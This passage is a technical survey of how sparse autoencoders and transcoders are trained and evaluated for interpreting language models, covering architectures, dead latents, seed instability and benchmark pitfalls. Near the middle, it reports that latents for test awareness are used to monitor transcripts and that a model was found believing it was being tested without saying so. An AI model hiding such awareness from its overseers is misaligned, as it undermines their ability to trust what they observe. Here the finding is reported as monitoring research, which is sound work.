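Zeroing can also push a neuron in the wrong direction. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true. Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one. The neutral value is 2, halfway between. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement reverses its signal, because zero lies beyond the value for "false". On the false statement, zero strengthens the signal for "false". If the two activations were 3 and −3, zero would be neutral and would only remove the signal.

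Switching off a neuron can understate its importance because of how the rest of the network responds. Ahmad and colleagues found that many later neurons partly oppose the ones that carry the verdict. This opposition is always present and shrinks in proportion as the verdict signal weakens, so removing an important neuron also reduces the opposition, and the prediction changes less than it otherwise would. Of 81 later units that they tested in four models, 52 did this and 16 reinforced the signal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) likewise finds components that seem unimportant in the intact model but become important once the main circuit is removed. A group in Llama with this kind of backup could be fully responsible for the prediction on a prompt and still fail the necessity test, so some of the prompts that Shilov and colleagues count as unexplained may have a group that explains them.

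## Training a sparse dictionary

Unlike a group of neurons, a sparse dictionary can use any direction in activation space, including one to which dozens of neurons each contribute a little. But the training settings affect which units come out. The usual procedure is:

1. Choose a site in the network, such as the residual stream after a particular layer.
2. Run the network on a lot of text and record the activation vector at that site for each token.
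3. Choose the number of latents, called the dictionary's width, and roughly how many should be active on each token.
4. Train an encoder and a decoder to rebuild the vectors.
5. Discard the latents that never activate.
6. Describe the rest, using the text that activates them and the words they promote.

A dictionary doesn't need preferred axes, so it is often trained on the residual stream. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024) used a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4, because they expected a layer near the end to contain many concepts without being specialised for predicting the next token. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025) describe a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, covering three sites in every layer: the attention heads' outputs, the MLP block's output and the residual stream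 after the block. The typical size of a vector can differ by orders of magnitude between sites, so they first divide the vectors at each site by a constant. Otherwise, the same settings would have very different effects.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The basic sparse autoencoder, or SAE, has two equations:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Suppose x is a residual stream vector with 4,096 numbers, and the dictionary is eight times as wide, with 32,768 latents. The encoder subtracts a constant vector b_dec from x, takes the dot product of the result with each latent's row of W_enc, adds a constant for that latent, and replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives f, the list of latent activations. The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's direction, which is a column of W_dec, then sums the results and adds b_dec to get the reconstruction x̂. W_enc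 and W_dec each have about 134 million weights.

If about 50 latents are active on each token, 50 directions and their strengths represent 4,096 numbers. The average latent is then active on one token in 655, or about 1.5 million times in a billion tokens of training text.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. On its own it would be useless, because a dictionary this wide could copy the vector, with one latent for the positive values of each coordinate and another for the negative values. The second term, an L1 penalty, increases with the activation of each latent, and λ determines how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for sparsity. The decoder directions must have length 1. Otherwise training could halve all the activations and double the lengths of all the directions, which would halve the penalty without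 changing the reconstruction.

The L1 penalty removes weak activations, but it also shrinks the strong ones. Suppose x − b_dec is exactly 5 times one latent's direction, and let f be that latent's activation. The loss is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the activation is 4.5 instead of 5, and any concept with a strength below 0.5 gets an activation of zero.

The squared error also doesn't measure how much a mistake matters to the network, so the dictionary could miss a concept that has a small effect on x but a large effect on the next word. McDougall and colleagues therefore fine-tuned some of their dictionaries with an extra loss term for the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions when the reconstruction replaces x.

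Finding the best few directions out of thousands is computationally hard, and this encoder uses only one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Bricken and colleagues chose such a weak method partly because a stronger search might find concepts in the activations that the network itself can't extract. An encoder of this kind is about as powerful as an MLP layer.

### TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka

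Later designs mostly change how the encoder decides which latents are active. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and leaves values above it unchanged. Here is an invented example with four latents and two tokens:

| | Values before the activation function | ReLU | TopK with k = 2 | JumpReLU with thresholds of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
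| Token A | 6, 0.4, 0.3, −2 | 6, 0.4, 0.3, 0 | 6, 0.4, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0, 0 |
| Token B | 5, 4, 3, −1 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 3, 0 |

TopK needs no sparsity penalty, so it doesn't shrink the activations, and researchers can set the number of active latents directly. Gao and colleagues found that it reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same sparsity. But it gives every token the same number of active latents, even though some tokens presumably involve more concepts than others. BatchTopK, a variant, fixes only the average number per token. For the two tokens in the table, it would keep the four largest values overall, one for A and three for B.

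JumpReLU also lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. Its penalty depends on how many latents are active, not how strongly, so it doesn't shrink their activations either. However, this count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training has to use an approximate gradient. McDougall and colleagues penalise the squared distance from a target count. They also penalise latents that are active too often, which let them eliminate latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

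Matryoshka training changes the reconstruction term to the sum of the errors from several reconstructions, each using a longer prefix of the list of latents. With 32,768 latents, the prefixes might be the first 2,048, the first 8,192 and all of them. The first 2,048 have to rebuild the vector reasonably well by themselves, which favours general concepts, and the later ones can add detail. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, this helps reduce absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive where a more specific one is active. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether it also fixes the splitting of latents in wider dictionaries.

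### Dead latents

Some latents stop activating during training and never recover, because they then get no gradient from the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died in this way without measures to prevent it.

One cause of dead latents is a large component that all the activation vectors share. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analyzes the case where this component is much larger than the differences between tokens. A latent's value then depends almost entirely on how well its reading direction happens to align with the shared component, so the same latents have the highest values on every token. In the extreme case, a TopK dictionary with 8,192 latents and k = 64 starts with 64 usable latents, and the other 99.2% are dead. Subtracting b_dec should help if it is close to the average activation.

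Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match inputs that the dictionary reconstructed poorly. Gao and colleagues instead initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent starts with the same encoder and decoder directions. They also add a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations.

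"Dead" in these figures means inactive for 10 million tokens. A latent for a concept that occurs once in 50 million tokens would usually count as dead, so discarding dead latents can also discard rare concepts. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests dictionaries on artificial data, Matryoshka dictionaries had an especially large number of dead latents when only about 15 latents were active at a time. The latents counted as dead still activated occasionally, but too rarely to meet the threshold.

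### Transcoders

An SAE shows what a vector contains but not how the network computed it. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It reads the input of an MLP block and learns to produce the block's output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + sparsity penalty

A transcoder is a wider and sparser substitute for the block. It makes a computation easier to trace because the nonlinearity between one layer's latents and the next is inside the transcoder. If the attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed, one latent's direct effect on a later one is its activation times the dot product of its output direction with the later latent's reading direction. With an activation of 4 and a dot product of 0.5, the earlier latent adds 2 to the later one's input. But a transcoder only has to match the block's output on the training text, so it may compute that output by different steps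 from the original neurons.

A skip transcoder adds a term W_skip x to the output, so the latents don't have to represent the linear part of the block's behaviour. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If several layers in a row strengthen the same concept, a single latent can represent it across those layers, whereas separate transcoders would need one latent in each.

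Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute and memory. In a model with 32 layers, the latents need 528 decoder matrices, one for each pairing of a layer they read from with a layer they write to, while separate transcoders need 32. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest models. On a test prompt, McDougall and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder needed fewer latents than separate transcoders to account for a given share of the influence on the output.

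### The one-layer demonstration

*Towards Monosemanticity* convinced many researchers to use dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of their one-layer transformer.

In the main dictionary, one latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. When the latent is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are Arabic, but above an activation of 5, 98% are. Subtracting the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing the latent at a high value made the model produce Arabic text.

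Looking at single neurons would not have revealed the Arabic latent. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. The latent's direction has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest by magnitude are negative. The neuron most correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

Bricken and colleagues chose this latent because it was easy to test, so they also compared latents and neurons more broadly. The human rater who gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 found latents more interpretable. In an automated test, the language model Claude read a description of each unit and judged whether the unit would promote a given token. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

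Later work has changed how researchers interpret these results. Cammarata now disputes that neurons needed untangling. The comparison also came from a very small model with ReLU neurons. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of concepts, which a large enough dictionary would find and a smaller one would summarise. If so, the dictionary's width would matter little, and repeated training runs should find mostly the same concepts.

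### Width

In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary with 512 latents, one latent responds to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their dictionary with 4,096 latents has three for base64: one responds more to letters, one responds more to digits, and one responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Their dictionary with 16,384 latents has many more. Another of their dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

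This splitting fits the conjecture, since the three latents together cover about the same text as the original. But Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that splitting isn't all that happens in wider dictionaries. They asked whether latents could be canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set that can't be broken down further. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for a Gemma model.

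A small dictionary can miss concepts entirely, as well as merge them. This can be tested by copying latents from a larger dictionary into the smaller one. Reconstruction improves if the copied latents add information the smaller dictionary lacked, and worsens if they duplicate information it already had. In GPT-2, most of the latents that improved reconstruction had directions with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller dictionary. By that criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary were new compared with the dictionary half its size. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary has no similar latent.

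Wider dictionaries have a different problem, which is that they can learn latents for combinations of concepts instead of for the individual concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents could have one for each combination, so that only one is active. The combined latent also has a lower L1 penalty, even if the network treats colour and shape as entirely separate. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and both have strength 1, the penalty is 2λ for two latents and √2 λ, or about 1.41λ, for a single latent pointing halfway between them.

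To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It reconstructed each direction from about four of its 2,304 latents, called "meta-latents". The meta-latents for an Albert Einstein latent included ones for science, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

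This suggests that many latents are combinations, but the evidence is weaker than the Einstein example implies. The other four options were random, so "famous German scientist" only had to fit Einstein better than it fit, say, rugby. The same description wouldn't distinguish him from Max Planck. The meta-latents also explain only 55% of the variance in the directions, and whatever is specific to Einstein may be in the other 45%.

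The reconstruction error doesn't identify the right width either. In GPT-2 it fell with every doubling, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, and showed no sign of stopping at a width that might match the number of concepts. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible vector. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly with one active latent, but it would explain nothing. Width therefore sets the level of detail, much as the resolution parameter does in a co-activation graph, and more than one level can be useful.

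### Random seeds

Two dictionaries trained with the same settings can differ because training starts from random weights. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared individual latents across seeds.

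Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries, each with 32,768 latents, on the sixth MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both dictionaries saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then used an algorithm to pair the latents of one dictionary with those of the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. For dictionaries with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

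Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia block, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Longer training increased the overlap between dictionaries, while more latents or a higher k reduced it. ReLU dictionaries overlapped with each other more than TopK ones did.

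Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 to find which latents fail to reappear. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries contain a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% do. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 42%, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used half as many latents.

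The dictionary's design made a large difference. In the next table, explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| Type | Average active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
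| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Switching from ReLU to TopK improved reconstruction but made the latents less reproducible. With more training, the share of unstable latents in the TopK dictionary fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable latents were also less important. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for their lower activity, still damaged the model's predictions much less. Instability therefore seems to be a minor problem for most of what a dictionary represents, but it could still matter to someone looking for a rare behaviour, which barely affects average damage.

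Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same thing. If twenty concepts lie in one plane, a few latents can cover the plane at many different angles, and the seed determines which angles they take. In an artificial dataset with 80 ordinary directions and 20 in a shared plane, the latents for the ordinary directions reappeared almost every time, but those for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The unstable latents in GPT-2 are consistent with this explanation because, as a set, they occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every run, though this doesn't prove that every unstable latent has this cause.

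### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose call the latents a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary widths for each task. Neither group concludes that researchers should abandon dictionaries.

How much a dictionary's lack of uniqueness matters depends on the task. If removing a latent for Arabic script damages the model's Arabic, the experiment shows that this direction affects the model, even if another dictionary would have split the latent in three. But the lack of uniqueness is a serious problem for researchers who hoped to list all of a model's concepts and so verify, for instance, that it would never lie. If a dictionary has no latent for deception, a different seed or a greater width might have produced one.

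Training several dictionaries gives some protection against results that depend on the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from different runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. This method makes the result more reproducible, but it tends to leave out latents that only a few runs find. Gemma Scope 2 includes versions of some dictionaries trained from other seeds, so others can at least check whether a latent reappears.

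### What laboratories do now

Large laboratories still use dictionaries but have become less interested in perfecting them. McDougall and colleagues write that they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" than about analysing large circuits and debugging strange behaviour. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

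Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that researchers at the company typically start with transcripts in which a model behaves in a worrying way. They look for important active latents, such as ones for distress or for awareness of being tested, and then use these to monitor other transcripts or trace how the behaviour arises. The main practical difficulty is the number of activations. With 50 active latents per token, a 300-token reply produces 15,000 activations, many of them about syntax or word choice.

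One experiment trained two SAEs on activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary one and one on the residual stream averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. Averaging leaves only about 50 latent activations per turn. In a conversation where an AI assistant wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary SAE's most active latents were about arithmetic and digits, while the averaged SAE's most active latent was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judged the averaged latents to be the better description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it used the latents to pick the right turn from ten, it was correct 74% of the time with the averaged ones and 95% with the ordinary ones, which often identify specific words.

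Anthropic also has a method that doesn't use a fixed list of latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Researchers used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The descriptions are easier to read than a list of latents, but the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable components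 and towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

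## Checking reconstruction and coverage

Shilov and colleagues report that their neuron groups explain about a tenth of prompts. Papers on dictionary learning tend to report scores such as 85% or 98%. These percentages measure very different things, and a dictionary can score high without finding the concepts the network uses.

### Variance explained

The simplest score compares activation vectors with their reconstructions:

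variance explained = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is an activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction, x̄ is the average activation vector, and E is an average over tokens. A dictionary that always returned x̄ would score 0, and one that reconstructed every x exactly would score 1.

Some software instead calculates the ratio for each vector and then averages the ratios, which can change the result a lot. Suppose one vector has a squared distance of 100 from the average and a squared error of 10, and another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. The formula above gives about 90%, while averaging the ratios gives 70%.

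The score also means little without the number of active latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained a JumpReLU dictionary with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, which explained 85% of the variance with about 160 active latents per token. The *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, a public collection for a newer Google model, lists a dictionary that explains 97%. But that dictionary uses 1,151 active latents on average to rebuild vectors of only 1,536 numbers, so it barely simplifies them.

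Like the basic training loss, variance explained does not measure how much each error affects the model. McDougall and colleagues found that dictionaries for the residual stream left about as much variance unexplained as those for attention and MLP outputs, but consistently increased the model's loss more.

### Loss after substitution

To measure that damage, researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and see how much the loss rises. Many papers convert the rise into a score called loss recovered, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define in a form equivalent to this:

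loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean)

L_clean is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction inserted, and L_zero is its loss with the activation set to zero.

Suppose the clean loss is 2.0, zeroing the layer raises it to 10, and inserting the SAE raises it to 2.4. The score is (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2.0), or 95%, but the loss is 20% higher than the clean loss. The geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls from 13.5% to 9.1%.

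The score is high mostly because zeroing a layer does so much damage. You would get a loss of 10 by guessing evenly among 22,000 tokens. A separate, much smaller language model with a loss of 2.4 would also score 95%, although we would learn nothing about the larger model from it.

The score also depends on the baseline. If replacing the activation with its average gave a loss of 6, the same dictionary would score 90% against that baseline. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) uses a similarly named score, 2 − L_SAE/L_clean, which would be 80% here. Reporting the three losses themselves is therefore safer.

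Loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so a substitution can change the relative probabilities of the other tokens without changing the loss. KL divergence includes those changes, although some of them may be noise that doesn't need explaining.

### Lost training compute

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has argued for translating the damage from inserting a dictionary into lost training compute. This means estimating how much compute it would take to train a model that performs only as well as the original does with the dictionary inserted. He prefers this measure because loss gets harder to reduce as it falls, so an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Loss recovered is on a linear scale and doesn't reflect this difference.

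Suppose a family of models follows the curve L = 1.6 + 0.4 × c^(−0.15), where c is training compute and the model under study has c = 1. The dictionary that recovered 95% of the loss raises this model's loss from 2.0 to 2.4. On the curve, a loss of 2.4 corresponds to c = 0.01, so using the dictionary is equivalent to cutting the model's training compute by 99%. For a weaker model on the same curve, with a loss of 4.0, the same rise of 0.4 would be equivalent to a cut of only 64%.

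The figures from a real dictionary are also far apart. Gao and colleagues inserted their dictionary with 16 million latents into GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing the activations, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq guessed that most other dictionaries do worse. Tracing a computation through several layers also requires several dictionaries rather than one, and their errors may add up.

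Leo Gao agreed that comparing with zeroing gives misleadingly large numbers. He proposed checking not only reconstruction but also whether researchers can give necessary and sufficient conditions for each latent to activate. A second criterion is needed because a layer's own coordinates reconstruct it perfectly without explaining anything.

Neel Nanda agreed with Bushnaq's point but thought the correct scaling curve was hard to find in practice. The choice of curve can change the estimate considerably. If the invented curve's floor were 1.2 instead of 1.6, with the clean loss still at 2.0, a loss of 2.4 would correspond to 7% of the compute instead of 1%. Nanda normally uses the plain rise in loss. He also guessed that dictionaries could be useful despite a large drop in effective compute, and wanted to judge them more by how much they help with practical tasks.

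The compute figure seems the least misleading of these measures for judging whether someone has explained a model's behaviour. It matters much less to someone who wants one latent that detects Arabic text.

### The error term

The error term, e = x − x̂, is the part of an activation x that the dictionary's reconstruction x̂ leaves out. Adding it back restores the model exactly, however bad the dictionary is. This is convenient for experiments on single latents, because the rest of the model keeps working normally. But the latents don't explain any behaviour that depends on e.

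Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that inserting a dictionary's reconstruction into GPT-2 changed the predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. So the reconstruction errors fell disproportionately along directions the model was sensitive to, whereas random noise would probably do little harm.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the reconstruction error into a part that a linear function of x can predict and a nonlinear remainder, then trained new SAEs on each. The SAEs trained on the remainder reconstructed their target less well and had less interpretable latents. This suggests that the remainder contains fewer of the ordinary concepts that a wider dictionary would pick up.

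For one layer of a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* fits the share of unexplained variance with the curve 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317), where W is the number of latents. The curve gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. If the trend continues, the unexplained share never falls below 18.6%, however many latents are added. Adding the linear prediction of the error lowers this floor to 12.2%, so a linear function of x can recover some of the information the dictionary misses. McDougall and colleagues still list as an open problem how much dictionaries miss and how much this matters in practice.

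### High scores with the wrong concepts

Good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents are the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial vectors, each a sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. They gave every dictionary the correct number of total and active latents, and counted a direction as found if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all the directions were equally common, a TopK dictionary found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions (BatchTopK found three). In a more realistic version, where some directions were much rarer than others, variance explained didn't distinguish the four designs. All of them explained about 71%, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

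The vectors had only 100 dimensions, which makes the test unusually hard. By the estimate in Linsefors's argument, 20 active directions in 100 dimensions produce interference of about 0.45, compared with 0.26 for 160 active directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. The exact recovery rates may not hold for language models, but the test shows that variance explained doesn't distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one.

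A dictionary can even improve its reconstruction by fitting noise. *SynthSAEBench* reports that dictionaries with a more powerful encoder, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed artificial activations better by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true directions.

### SAEBench

Because of such problems, Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs on eight measures. Their benchmark, SAEBench, includes loss recovered and an automated interpretability score, which applies the detection test for neuron descriptions to latents. Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can classify texts by a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can make the model output that Paris is in Japan while it still outputs that Parisians speak French.

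The dictionaries that reconstructed best didn't reliably do best on other measures. Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed slightly worse than TopK ones, but they separated concepts much better. ReLU dictionaries had the worst loss recovered, yet did best at probing with a single latent when more than 200 latents were active per token.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) recommends dropping two of these other measures, both of which test whether switching off a few latents removes one concept and spares others. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as the dictionaries trained. At its standard setting, one of the two also ranked a perfect dictionary for artificial data below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries.

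Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka designs from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the designs with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other metrics, a different design scored best with each seed. Reconstruction is the easiest property to measure precisely, which may be why papers keep reporting it even though it isn't the property people most want to know about.

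### Random directions

Another way to check a score is to see how well a partly random dictionary does. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B in which either the decoder or the encoder kept its random starting directions, while the rest of the dictionary could learn. In this table, the first row is for JumpReLU dictionaries and the others are for BatchTopK:

| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Random decoder | Random encoder |
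| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

A single-latent probing score of 0.70 is therefore not evidence of a well-trained decoder. Among tens of thousands of latents, one will probably correlate with the concept by chance. Variance explained and RAVEL scores did fall clearly, so these metrics detect at least something that ordinary training adds.

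Korznikov and colleagues go further and conclude that the random baselines match ordinary dictionaries on all the standard measures. They base this mainly on a third baseline, whose decoder directions could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. It explained 79% of the variance, scored 0.88 for interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary dictionary, and did as well or better on RAVEL.

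But this baseline can learn a lot. It allows a direction made of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular concept direction, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen dictionaries are the better control, and they support the narrower conclusion that some standard measures give similar scores whether or not a dictionary has learned its directions.

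### Dictionaries for untrained networks

A different control randomises the language model and trains the dictionary normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model before any training
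- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, as a control that should fail

For each version, they trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at several layers, using 100 million tokens. Each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, with 32 active per token. They sampled 100 latents from each dictionary and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them. The model then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a text had activated the latent.

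In Pythia 6.9B, the interpretability scores for the trained model and the three randomised ones overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Variance explained was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised models. The gap in interpretability between trained and randomised models was larger in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also trained dictionaries on ten times as much data for two of the models and got similar results.

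An untrained network can yield interpretable latents because its input is still real text. The same token always has the same embedding, and random layers preserve much of the embeddings' structure. In the untrained Pythia 6.9B, one latent in layer 12 responds to the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or shoes. A language model can easily describe such a latent, but the untrained network hasn't learned anything about trainers.

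Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, as you would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models it tended to stay low.

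The control shows that an average interpretability score can come largely from latents for single words, and that researchers need to look for something an untrained network couldn't produce. It doesn't show that dictionaries learn nothing from trained networks, because only the trained model had a noticeable set of latents that were both spread over many tokens and well described. High entropy isn't enough by itself, since the noise control had the highest entropy.

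Loss recovered doesn't help with this comparison, because a random network predicts text terribly with or without the dictionary.

### What coverage figures count

The neuron groups cover 10.3% of the prompts, and it is clear that the rest are unexplained. But a dictionary returns a code for every input. A TopK dictionary with k = 50 will normally list 50 active latents for a news article, a corrupted file or pure noise, and the list doesn't show how large the reconstruction error is.

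An average score doesn't show how many inputs a dictionary handles well. Suppose dictionary A causes a KL divergence of 0.4 on each of ten prompts, while dictionary B causes 0.1 on nine prompts and 3.1 on the tenth. Both average 0.4. Under the limit of 0.2 that Shilov and colleagues use for sufficiency, A covers none of the prompts and B covers 90% of them.

Averaging would be just as misleading for neuron groups. If we used a group wherever one passed and left the model unchanged everywhere else, the average divergence would be at most 0.103 × 0.2, or about 0.02. This would look excellent only because the method would leave most prompts unexplained.

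The methods also replace different parts of the model. A residual-stream dictionary has to reconstruct the whole stream at its layer, usually at every token. A neuron group replaces only the MLP blocks of some layers, at the last token, and leaves the rest of the stream intact. But the dictionary can use different latents for each token, while a group has fixed members. The groups also get several chances to pass on each prompt, so it makes no sense to rank 10.3% of prompts below 85% of variance or 98.2% of loss.

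Coverage can also mean the share of known concepts that a dictionary contains. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, propose checking this in image models by testing whether a few latents, added together with positive weights, can reproduce directions learned from human labels. This check helps choose between dictionaries that reconstruct equally well, but it can't detect a missing concept that nobody has labelled.

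### A common test

Comparing the two methods fairly would require giving them the same task. The tests for neuron groups can be adapted for this:

1. Use the same model and the same new prompts for both methods, including kinds of text that neither saw during training or grouping.
2. Choose the same layers and the same token, and keep only the prompts where removing those layers' MLP outputs changes the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7, as in the test of layer necessity.
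3. Allow each method the same number of units in total, such as 16, and choose them with the same attribution score. Either both methods choose freely on each prompt, or both use lists fixed in advance.
4. For the neurons, keep the chosen 16 and set the others in those layers to their averages. For the dictionary, use transcoders for the same MLP blocks, keep 16 latents and set the others to their averages, without adding back the error term.
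5. Count a prompt as covered if the KL divergence from the model's original prediction is at most 0.2.

Transcoders are the right kind of dictionary here because, like the neurons, they account for the MLP blocks' output. Using averages gives both methods a constant background, so neither has to use units to represent it. Always-on neurons and latents that are active on nearly every token should count towards the 16.

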